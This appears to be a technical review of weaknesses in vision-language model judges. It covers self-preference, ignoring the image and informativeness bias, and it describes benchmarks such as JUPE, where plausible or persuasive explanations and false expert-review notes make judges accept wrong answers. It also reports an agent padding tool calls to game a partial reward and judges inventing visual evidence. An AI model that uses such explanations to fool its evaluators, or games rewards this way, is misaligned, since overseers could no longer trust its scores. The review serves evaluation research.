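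A wrong reference can lead several judges to make the same error. If the chains in the plough photograph were really slack, every judge told to trust the reference would still mark GPT-6 Astra wrong. Better reasoning would not help, because the judges are not given the photograph. Such mistakes could also distort later analysis. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort 8,573 failed answers by cause, also without the images, and it attributed 53% of them to perception. A correct answer marked wrong because of a faulty reference could easily be counted as a perception failure.

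Guo and colleagues limit this risk by checking the references. Only 522 of 3,466 questions passed all three rounds of review. Twenty people then answered those questions under the same conditions as the models and scored 93.1%. Unless these people shared the question writers' mistakes, at most about 7% of the references are wrong, which is far too few to explain the best model's score of 53.6%.

Human audits can detect shared errors directly if the auditors have the original evidence. Long and colleagues ran a blinded audit in which people labeled 100 random cases, given the image, the question, the model's answer and any tool outputs. They agreed with the judge in 97 cases, for a kappa of 0.94. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The cases also mix two tasks, grading answers and deciding whether a tool call was necessary, so the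 agreement rate does not isolate the judge's accuracy at grading answers. When two judges have already graded everything, auditors would learn most about $s$ from the answers on which the judges agree. Finding no grading errors in a random sample of 300 such answers would put $s$ below about 1%.

Correct verdicts can still make a bad training signal if the reference covers too little. Long and colleagues also wrote references for intermediate steps, listing the evidence that each question requires. In one version, they rewarded the agent for aiming its tool calls at the listed evidence, but did not reward it for extracting the information or penalise repeats. This agent averaged 5.36 calls per question and scored 34.6% on search tasks, against 1.55 calls and 59.4% with the full reward. In one example, it found a game's release date on the first search and then ran eight more, all of which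 the judge could have assessed correctly.

### Favouritism towards a judge's own family

A judge may favour its own answers or those of other models made by the same company. It is hard to tell whether such a preference reflects bias or better answers, as when GPT-5.4 preferred its own answers in Zhao and colleagues' test.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, address this with a procedure called Philautia-Eval. Twelve VLMs each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images, and all twelve scored every caption. They did so once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing 1.296 million scores. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gave to writer $i$. The procedure standardises these averages twice:

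$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad \tilde\phi_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - m_i}{s_i}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of judge $j$'s scores across writers, so the first step removes differences in strictness between judges. The second step uses $m_i$ and $s_i$, the mean and standard deviation of writer $i$'s adjusted scores across judges, to remove differences in writer quality, as rated by the twelve judges together. A positive $\tilde\phi_{ii}$ means a model rates its own captions higher than the judges do on average.

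All twelve models had positive self-scores, with and without references. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. Some models also favoured related models. Among the four models built on Qwen language models, nine of the twelve scores they gave one another were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors.

These numbers show whether a model rates itself higher or lower than the other judges do, but they are less informative about the size of the gap. With twelve judges, a self-score cannot exceed about 3.3, and a model would reach that maximum if the other eleven agreed exactly and it rated itself even slightly higher. InternVL2.5-8B is therefore an outlier in how it rates its own captions, but its self-score of 3.02 does not measure how many points it adds.

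A model can also score its own answer highly because it repeats a mistake in reading the image, rather than because it favors its own style. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture of some wood as beehives, added a beekeeper who was not there, and gave the caption full marks. It had the image both when captioning and when grading, but if it misread the image the same way both times, the caption would have matched its reading.

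Guo and colleagues estimate favouritism in percentage points instead. They first measure each judge's general leniency, or how far its scores exceed the mean of the other two judges' scores. For Claude Opus 5 this is 1.1 points. Claude Opus 5 scored Claude Fable 5 2.2 points above the other judges' mean, and subtracting its general leniency leaves 1.1 points of possible favouritism, or about six answers. The same calculation gives −0.4 for Claude Opus 5 judging itself, +0.4 for the Gemini judge on a Gemini model and −0.8 for the GPT judge on GPT-6 Astra. They conclude that they cannot detect favouritism at this scale, but they do not rule it out.

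The method slightly understates any favouritism, because the measure of a judge's general leniency includes its scores for its own family. Two of the five models are Claude models. If Claude Opus 5 gave both of them an extra point, its measured leniency would rise by 0.4, and the method would detect only the remaining 0.6 as favouritism.

In *VoxMem*, Gemini models gained a small advantage of 0.88 points relative to other companies' models when Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge instead of GPT-5.6 Luna. Errors by GPT-5.6 Luna may explain part of this. It wrongly accepted 32 refusals, which would account for about a third of a point if they all came from other companies' models.

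These results are compatible. An advantage of 0.88 points could go undetected in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and Koyama and colleagues measure favouritism on a scale that cannot be converted into points. Caption judges also have more freedom. They look at the image and choose a number from 0 to 100, and many different captions can deserve a high score. A judge in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* only decides whether an answer states a required fact. It does not see the image, so it cannot repeat a visual mistake it made when answering.

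Supplying references does not by itself remove favouritism, since the caption judges showed favouritism both with and without them. Adding references lowered GPT-4o's self-score from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. A few human captions show what a good caption might look like, but they do not determine whether another caption is right. The narrow yes-or-no question and the missing image may therefore matter more than the reference, though the studies also used different models and neither tested this directly.

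Koyama and colleagues propose using a panel of judges to reduce self-preference. A weighted combination of five judges had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Some of that improvement follows from the scoring procedure, which measures distance from the judges' average opinion, because a panel is itself an average. The panel's rank correlation with human ratings was about the same as GPT-4o's on one caption benchmark (0.564 against 0.561) and somewhat lower on another (0.590 against 0.615). The panel also requires five models to score every caption.

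## Judges that decide almost without the image

A judge without a reference answer needs the image to tell which response is true. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures how much judges use the image by running them on the same pairs of responses with and without it. The image reliance score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. The pairs come from the two preference datasets already described, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench.

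| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: with / without image | VL-RewardBench: with / without image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 66.45% / 65.46% | 61.12% / 57.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92% / 64.94% | 56.25% / 53.71% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28% / 62.46% | 59.46% / 55.44% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% / 59.96% | 48.83% / 46.31% |

GPT-4o's image reliance score on MLLM-as-a-Judge was 0.99 points, equivalent to about 77 of the 7,756 pairs. LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly worse on that dataset with the image than without it. The highest score among the six judges tested was 4.02 points across both datasets.

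A low score could mean that judges ignore the image, or that the text alone is usually enough to tell which response people preferred. The evidence partly supports both explanations.

### A preference for the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues call an answer informative if it goes well beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. Each added detail may also be wrong. "A Boeing 747" is more informative than "a commercial airliner", but it is a bad answer if the photograph does not show which model the plane is.

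To find out whether such details sway judges, they had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers, without the image, and pick the more informative answer. In most pairs people had preferred that answer too. Call a pair misleading if people preferred the less informative one. Informativeness bias is then the judge's accuracy on the ordinary pairs minus its accuracy on the misleading pairs:

$$B = A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{misleading}}$$

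For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, $B$ is 59.0 points. Misleading pairs make up 32% of that dataset and overall accuracy is 66.45%, which is enough to recover both parts:

$$0.68\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.32\,A_{\text{misleading}} = 66.45$$

$$A_{\text{ordinary}} = 66.45 + 0.32 \times 59.0 \approx 85.3, \qquad A_{\text{misleading}} \approx 85.3 - 59.0 = 26.3$$

GPT-4o would be right about 56% of the time, close to guessing, if there were equal numbers of ordinary and misleading pairs. When the researchers balanced the data by discarding ordinary pairs, judges' accuracy did fall to around 55%.

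The dataset's mix of ordinary and misleading pairs also explains how a judge can decide without the image. A rule that always picks the more informative answer would be right on every ordinary pair and wrong on every misleading one, which gives 68% accuracy. None of the eight judges later tested on this dataset beat that with a standard prompt, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.63%.

The image has some effect that the overall score does not show. Informativeness bias was higher for every judge without the image, by up to 18.6 points. If the image adds 2 points overall and lowers the bias by 18.6 in data with 32% misleading pairs, it must raise accuracy by about 15 points on misleading pairs and lower it by about 4 on ordinary ones. The image changes many of such a judge's verdicts, but the overall gain is small because the improvement is on the smaller group of pairs and losses on the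 larger group partly cancel it.

### Other explanations for the gap

Informative answers are usually longer, and many judges favour length. To separate the effects of informativeness and length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness but no new information, and kept only pairs that ended up within five words of each other. GPT-4o's bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Across four judges and both datasets, between 26.0 and 45.5 points remained, so length explains part of the bias but not most of it. The remaining bias may be overstated, because the better answer in misleading pairs is usually the one that gets padded, and judges would mark it down if they dislike repetition.

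GPT-4o scored 26.3% on misleading pairs, and none of the five judges with a published breakdown reached 40%. These pairs may also be harder, since the judge has to find a visual error inside a fluent, detailed answer. But difficulty alone would only pull accuracy down towards 50%, so something else was biasing the judges towards the wrong answer.

The judges may have favored more informative answers without ignoring the image. People preferred the more informative answer 68% of the time in this dataset, so it is a sensible guess for a judge that cannot tell from the image which answer is right. A large informativeness bias could therefore appear both in a judge that reads images poorly and in one that reads them well but doesn't use that information.

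Errors in the human labels can also inflate the measured bias, because the method treats those labels as correct. Most pairs are ordinary, so a wrong label usually puts an ordinary pair in the misleading class. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, about 11% of the pairs classed as misleading would be mislabeled, against 2% of those classed as ordinary. A perfect judge would then show a bias of about 9 points. With 10% wrong labels, it would show about 19. The researchers corrected the errors they found by hand, and even 19 points is far below 59, but small differences in bias between judges are not reliable.

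People may also prefer the less informative answer for reasons unrelated to whether the answers match the image. In one pair, the question is what fills the balloon a boy is holding. The less informative answer is a light gas, while the more informative one never identifies what is inside. A judge could reject the more informative answer without looking at the photograph.

GPT-4o's labels for informativeness seem reliable, since they matched human labels on 91% and 94% of samples from the two datasets. But the prompt asked for relevance, completeness and conciseness as well as depth and detail, which is close to asking which answer reads better. The "informativeness bias" may therefore be a broader preference for better-written text. GPT-4o is also one of the judges being tested, so using its labels could inflate its own measured bias, but LLaVA-1.6-34B had a slightly larger bias (60.2 points)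 under the same labels.

### Judges that contradict their own answers

The study's strongest claim is that a model often answers a question correctly when asked directly, but then, as a judge, picks the response that contradicts its own answer. The study supports this with worked examples and doesn't count how often it happens.

Two of the examples suggest a somewhat different fault, in which the judge misdescribes the image to match the wrong answer, rather than noticing the error and forgiving it because the answer is detailed. Phi-4-multimodal described a laptop under a cat as black, but as a judge it preferred a caption that called the laptop silver, and criticised the other caption for leaving out the silver colour. GPT-4o correctly read the heading at the top of the left page of an open book when asked what was written there, but as a judge it placed that heading on the right page,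 as the wrong answer did.

In an intermediate experiment, GPT-4o first answered the question itself, then used its answer as a reference when comparing the two responses. Accuracy on misleading pairs rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%, which gives a rough idea of how far a judge's own knowledge can help. The gain should have been larger if GPT-4o had usually known the answer and merely failed to use it. Park and colleagues' test remains the better measure of how often judges fail to use what they know. In that test, a smaller judge could report the altered detail in about half of the comparisons it got wrong.

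GPT-4o also became too strict when it used its own answer as a reference. It rejected correct details because its short answer did not mention them, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 85.3% to 80.7%.

### BIRCH: correct the answers, then compare

Zou and colleagues propose a fix called BIRCH, which gives the judge a fuller reference built from the candidate answers. It needs no training or tools.

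1. The model checks each candidate answer against the image. It fixes errors, removes claims that the image cannot support and notes why. "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, called the anchor. Every detail from either candidate is now in the anchor, either confirmed or corrected.
3. In a second call, the model sees the image, the original candidates and the anchor, and picks the better candidate.

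A model can use the text to decide which answer is better, so the first call instead has it check whether each statement fits the picture. MJ1, a judge trained by Kumar and colleagues, applies a related idea by writing down visual observations before it compares anything.

| GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge | All pairs | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
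| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

About two thirds of the 9.3-point gain comes from the misleading pairs. On a balanced set, GPT-4o would rise from about 56% to 68%. Across eight judges and both datasets, BIRCH added between 2.6 and 9.8 points. The larger gains went mostly to stronger models, which are better at correcting the candidates. Having GPT-4o caption the image first also takes two calls but left it at 65.8%, so an extra call is not enough by itself.

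BIRCH roughly doubles the time per pair, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one graphics processor. The image is the same with and without BIRCH, so when BIRCH corrects a wrong verdict, the deciding evidence was probably already legible in the input. BIRCH is therefore good evidence that a better procedure can recover some ignored detail.

Even with the anchor, GPT-4o is wrong on more than half of the misleading pairs. One cause is that the anchor can repeat an error from a candidate response. A chart showed 5,200 million likes for a TikTok user, but one response put the number at 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied that figure into the anchor and then chose that response. The prompt for the second call makes this worse by describing the anchor as reliable and accurate, although the model has just written it. In the balloon example, the anchor was right, but the judge still picked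 the more informative answer.

### Removing or swapping parts of the input

Accuracy with and without an image depends on the mix of answer pairs, as the 68% rule shows. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) has the judge score a single response from 1 to 10 instead of comparing answers, then score the same response again after a change to the query or the image. The test relies on an expectation about which way the score should move, not on human preferences.

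The benchmark has 1,804 samples, about 200 for each of nine changes, built on images and tasks from 29 older benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new queries meant to require both the text and the image, and twelve people screened them. Three smaller models wrote the responses.

Five of the changes should lower the score: replacing the image with a black one, deleting the query, doing both, substituting an unrelated query, and substituting an unrelated image. The other four should leave it alone: adding a description of the image to the query, adding an irrelevant image to a text-only task, altering the image's orientation or colours, and writing words from the query on the image. If $y$ is the original score and $\hat y$ the score after the change, the two measures are averages of

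$$\text{BD} = \frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{BC} = 1 - \frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)}$$

Bias-deviation (BD) applies to the five changes that matter and measures the fraction of the possible drop in score, so a fall from 9 to 3 earns 0.75. Bias-conformity (BC) applies to the four changes that do not matter, and an unchanged score earns 1. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 0 on the first five and 1 on the other four, so the baseline for the overall average is about 0.44.

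| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no query | Average of all nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 | 0.675 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.647 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.566 |

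The benchmark covers 26 models, four of them in two modes. Across all models and modes, judges lowered their scores by an average of 0.976 of the possible drop when the query did not match the response, but by only 0.516 when the image did not match. They often miss a mismatch between text and image, though they nearly always notice one between two texts.

The written feedback shows two ways judges approved responses despite receiving the wrong image. For a query that asked for the sum of numbers along a spiral, GPT-5.1 received a black square instead of the puzzle. It gave the response 10 out of 10, and its feedback included invented evidence that the last 5 in the image was followed by 1, 2 and 3. Qwen3-VL-30B received a photograph of elephants instead of a financial report. Its feedback mentioned the elephants and the lack of financial data, but it still approved the budget calculation.

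How far a score should fall when the image is missing is debatable, because a response that nobody can check might still be right. Lee and colleagues therefore let three judges answer "N/A" instead of giving a score. GPT-5 mini did so in 87% of cases when both image and query were missing, so its low figure there came largely from being forced to give a number. It abstained in only 9% of cases with a black image and 4% with an unrelated one, so the lack of an "N/A" option does not explain the results when the image was replaced.

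Prompting GPT-5 mini to break down the criteria and inspect the query, image and response separately raised its BD from 0.111 to 0.372 with a black image and from 0.183 to 0.399 with an unrelated one. The prompt also made the scores less stable under the harmless changes, lowering average BC from 0.916 to 0.889. Like BIRCH, it recovers part of the loss by changing only the judging procedure.

Most judges that the study tested with and without reasoning did better when they reasoned before answering. Claude Opus 4.5's BD with a black image rose from 0.539 to 0.680, though Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 0.336 to 0.177. Fine-tuning models as judges did not solve the problem, at least in two older families of open models, LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision. They scored between 0.147 and 0.238 with a black image, and the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic did worse than the 7-billion one.

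### Whether newer judges look at the image

The judges in Zou and colleagues' study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well behind the best models. *MM-JudgeBias* shows that some later models are much better at noticing a missing or unrelated image, but also that release date is a poor guide to this ability. GPT-5.1 is from the same generation as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but its scores are closer to those of Qwen2.5-VL.

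Noticing that a picture is black or shows elephants is also easier than checking a detail in the right picture. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, test the harder skill. They take a written line of reasoning with one false claim about the image, for example that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, and edit the image so that the claim becomes true. The text stays the same, so only a judge that uses the image should change its verdict. Their grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after this edit, minus the share that change when they only re-encode the image. In a separate detection test on the original image, the judge must score the correct reasoning above the version with the false claim. A judge that cannot see the image would succeed at most half the time.

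| Judge | Grounding score | Detects the false claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 50% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, did best on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly, although in *MM-JudgeBias* it lowered its score by 0.862 of the possible drop when the image was unrelated, even without extended reasoning. Part of its low detection rate may come from giving both versions the same score, which counts as a failure. The tests are small, with 242 cases in four datasets, and the errors are artificial.

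Khanbayov and Kurban also object to measuring image use by removing the image, since a judge may react to the absence of a picture regardless of what it showed. Four commercial judges, including GPT-4o, changed their verdict in 77% of cases on average when the image was blanked, but in only 57% when it was replaced with another image. The 77% figure also shows that a small difference in accuracy reveals little about a judge's individual verdicts. Newer judges do benefit from the picture. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that blanking it made eleven of them worse at separating right answers from wrong in 40 of 44 comparisons.

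Judges use the image unreliably, though "nearly blind" is too strong a description, even for GPT-4o. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that, on the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits to details it could read in the original picture. In the other cases, the judge may have missed the edit, or seen it but relied on the text instead, and their method cannot distinguish these cases.

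## How a plausible explanation makes judges accept wrong answers

Systems usually explain their answers, so a judge often receives both an argument for an answer and the image that could disprove it. Tests of informativeness bias compare different answers, so they cannot show how an explanation affects a judge's verdict on the same answer. Cai and colleagues measure this effect with the JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) benchmark, which keeps the image, question and answer fixed and changes only the explanation.

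JUPE has 250 questions about medical images, charts and scenes that tend to cause hallucinations. For the 180 questions in the main set, GPT-5.4 mini wrote one answer each, of which 96 were wrong and 84 right. Fourteen judges assessed the answers without a reference, choosing one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers count both "incorrect" labels as a rejection. Each answer appears under six conditions:

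- No explanation.
- Plain explanation: GPT-5.4 mini explains in 80 to 100 words why this is the answer, whether it is right or wrong.
- Chain of thought: the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote while producing the answer.
- Persuasion: a rewrite of that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement.
- Empty text: general remarks about "key visual elements" that would fit any image.
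- Mismatched text: the reasoning for a different question in the same domain.

According to one plain explanation, Pakistan's line is lowest at the right-hand end of a GDP per capita chart and Ethiopia's is just above it, so Ethiopia has the second-lowest value. The judge can check each step against the chart.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: none / plain / chain of thought | Right answers rejected: none / plain / chain of thought |
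| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% / 67.7% / 63.5% | 9.5% / 10.7% / 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% / 33.0% / 30.2% | 6.1% / 7.1% / 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% / 27.1% / 27.1% | 9.5% / 8.3% / 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% / 38.5% / 34.4% | 22.6% / 16.7% / 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% / 26.0% / 18.8% | 27.4% / 9.5% / 8.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% / 10.4% / 12.5% | 19.0% / 4.8% / 6.0% |
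| Mean of all 14 | 42.4% / 29.7% / 28.6% | 23.3% / 12.6% / 11.7% |

Even without an explanation, the average judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Adding a plain explanation lowered the share of wrong answers it rejected by 12.7 percentage points, and adding a chain of thought lowered it by 13.8. The share of right answers it rejected fell by almost as much, so overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Balanced accuracy fell by only about one point, so it would not show the change either.

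The scores that such a judge reports change far more. If a system is right 60% of the time, a judge with the average rates in the table would report 69.1% accuracy for bare answers and 81.5% for answers with a chain of thought. The reported score would rise by more than 12 points with no change in the system's actual accuracy.

A judge also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation. With empty text instead of an explanation, it accepted 10%, since some verdicts would change anyway because the order of the labels varies between conditions.

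### Leniency and discrimination

A plausible explanation might lead judges to accept more wrong answers by making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or by making them more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a framework from research on human perception, separates these two possibilities.

Suppose each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness that has a position on a single scale. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every answer above some threshold. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. At $c = 0$ the judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers, and a negative $c$ means it leans towards acceptance. If $R_w$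 is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve: $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(16\%) \approx -1$. For the average judge without an explanation,

$$d' = -0.19 - (-0.73) = 0.54, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.19 - 0.73) = -0.46$$

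and with a chain of thought,

$$d' = -0.57 - (-1.19) = 0.62, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.57 - 1.19) = -0.88$$

The judge's criterion for rejecting an answer moves by 0.42, while $d'$, which measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, changes by less than 0.1. If only the criterion had moved, the judge would have rejected 27.1% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones, close to the observed 28.6% and 11.7%. If only $d'$ had changed, it would have rejected about 44% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones.

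Cai and colleagues calculate both measures for each judge and then average them, so their figures differ slightly. By their method, a chain of thought lowers $c$ by 0.45 and raises $d'$ by 0.09, and a plain explanation lowers $c$ by 0.39 and raises $d'$ by 0.04. The change in $c$ is far outside the margin of error, but the change in $d'$ is within it. The margin for $d'$ is wide, running from −0.10 to +0.31 with a chain of thought, so a moderate improvement in discrimination remains possible.

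Accuracy barely moved because these judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones so poorly that their accuracy could not fall much. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge with a $d'$ of 0.54 would be about 61% accurate at its best threshold, only 11 percentage points better than accepting every answer.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that models that separate right from wrong equally well can still have very different criteria. A judge with a low $d'$ needs better perception or more evidence, while a judge with a shifted criterion needs a stricter threshold. In JUPE, however, many errors get through even at the strictest threshold on the four-label scale, which accepts only answers labelled "definitely correct". Judges gave that label to 41.2% of wrong answers with plain explanations, up from 32.7% without them.

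### What in the explanation has the effect

Extra text alone does not make judges more lenient. Judges rejected slightly more answers with empty text than with no text; with empty text, they rejected 45.5% of wrong answers and 25.1% of right ones. With mismatched text, they rejected 74.5% of wrong answers and 54.0% of right ones, although the prompt asked only whether the final answer was correct. Mismatched text shifted $c$ by 0.95 towards rejection, about twice as far as a plausible explanation shifts it towards acceptance. Judges apparently treat the fit between explanation and answer as a sign of whether the answer is right.

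In the test with blank images, the eleven judges could not see the evidence they needed to check an answer. Without an explanation, they rejected 59.9% of wrong answers and 54.3% of right ones. Adding a plain explanation lowered those rates to 37.1% and 29.6%, so a description of a picture they could not see was enough to persuade many of the judges to accept an answer.

Deliberate persuasion lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, no more than plain explanation did. Positive emotional appeals, the least effective technique, lowered it by about 9 points, and threats lowered it by about 15. The amount of persuasive rhetoric in a text did not correlate with its effect. However, the texts were mild, so these results do not show that strong rhetoric is harmless. The generator had to preserve the original evidence and could not invent visual details. On a 1-to-5 scale of persuasive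 rhetoric, every technique averaged below 3, and plain explanations averaged about 1.5.

Explanations raised judges' ratings of wrong answers more when they were part of the same text as the answer. JUPE normally puts the answer and the explanation in separate fields. When the researchers merged them into one continuous response, as most systems would write it, a plain explanation raised six open judges' average rating of wrong answers by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 in the usual layout.

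Marking the image can also mislead judges. In a separate set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong answer, twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 57.5% when they came with a plain one. The researchers then drew a red box around the object the answer named, even when it was the wrong object, and the rejection rate fell to 50.3%. The box makes the named object easier to find but is not evidence that the question asks about that object.

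### Proprietary judges and two exceptions

Most of the average effect comes from open models. The eight open judges rejected 46% of wrong answers without an explanation and 25% with a plain one, while the six proprietary judges averaged 37% and 36%. Four of those six became more lenient, by 4 to 13 points depending on the judge and the type of explanation, but the other two became stricter, so the average barely changed. The changes for individual proprietary judges also involve few answers. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1%, a difference of 8 of the 96 wrong answers.

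The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rejected more wrong answers than any other proprietary judge. Its criterion rose by about 0.11 or 0.12 with both plausible explanations and empty text. GPT-5.6 Luna discriminated better with a plain explanation, which raised its $d'$ by 0.50. But empty text, which contains no evidence, also raised it by 0.29, so the explanation's content can account for less than half of the gain. Some of the gain may also be chance, because the number of answers was small. On the everyday scenes, Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8%.

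These figures probably understate what the proprietary judges can do, because the researchers ran them at the lowest reasoning setting each company offers. GPT-5.4 answered only 58.9% of the main set's questions correctly without extended reasoning, even though the researchers had already removed every question it got wrong with extended reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a study of text judges, found that models in thinking mode resisted every tested bias better than non-thinking models.

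Prompting an open judge to reason is less promising. When the six open judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a label, a plain explanation raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.12, compared with 0.14 when they gave a verdict directly. But when they reasoned first, they also rated wrong answers higher even without the explanation, so they ended up more lenient.

### Judges that can answer the question themselves

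The average judge could answer only 52% of the main-set questions, so many of the verdicts there may come from judges that could not read the evidence. The other 70 questions in JUPE are easy, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to them. Judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when these came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

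A judge that compared each wrong answer with its own would have rejected about 93% of them. The actual rejection rate was 9 points lower without an explanation and 16 points lower with one, mostly because the judge did not use evidence it could read. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet a persuasive explanation lowered its rejection rate by 6.2 points.

The average drop is 6 points on the easy questions and 12.5 points on the main set. Percentage differences shrink near the top of the scale, so the gap is narrower in units of $z$, where the fall is 0.23 on the easy questions and 0.34 on the main set. Knowing the answer seems to protect judges only partly from a plausible explanation. The easy set contains only wrong answers, so we can't use it to tell how much of this fall is a change in criterion.

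### Warnings and solving the question first

Cai and colleagues tried five fixes, each a single sentence added to the judge's prompt. The table gives averages for ten judges that saw persuasive explanations.

| Added sentence | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
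| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| None, and no explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |

Warnings about the explanation had almost no effect on average. Asking for caution had the largest effect, but about three quarters of its average gain came from two small Gemma models. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers, but also from 9.8% to 24.8% for right answers. For the other eight judges, the rejection rate for wrong answers rose by about two percentage points.

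When the formulas are applied to these averages, the explanation lowers $c$ from −0.50 to −0.95. The successful prompts partly reverse this, with $c$ rising to −0.79 when the judge is asked for caution and to −0.86 when it solves the problem first. $d'$ stays between 0.51 and 0.55 throughout, so a caution prompt mostly makes the judge stricter with every answer, including the right ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found the same pattern in a different setting.

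Judges often knew the answers to the easy questions, so having them solve the question first should work better. But the test was weak, because the same prompt told the judge to output only the letter of its verdict. With reasoning at its lowest setting, the judge had little or no room to work out an answer before comparing. Gemini 3 Flash still improved, rejecting 37.4% of wrong answers instead of 30.8%, with almost no change on right ones. In Zou and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's gain from answering first in a separate step was also modest.

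Warnings worked much better in a study of text judges. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, added fabricated citations to the wrong answer in each pair and told the judge to beware of authority cues. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 74.8%. The judge could disregard a specific cue that appeared only in wrong answers, whereas JUPE's warning is vaguer and both right and wrong answers come with explanations. Yin and colleagues also had judges critique and reconsider their first verdicts, which improved results for 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. But in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of an earlier score on a text judge in the one case tested.

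The last row of the table shows that hiding the explanation would recover more rejections of wrong answers than any of the five prompts, but judges would also reject more right answers. The explanation can be hidden when only a short final answer needs grading. Hiding it is harder when the judge must also assess the reasoning, or when an agent's claim of success is mixed into its trajectory.

Giving judges tools does not by itself remove the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) let judges run code and query databases, then added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the run. The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, even though they had collected decisive evidence.

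### When an explanation is evidence

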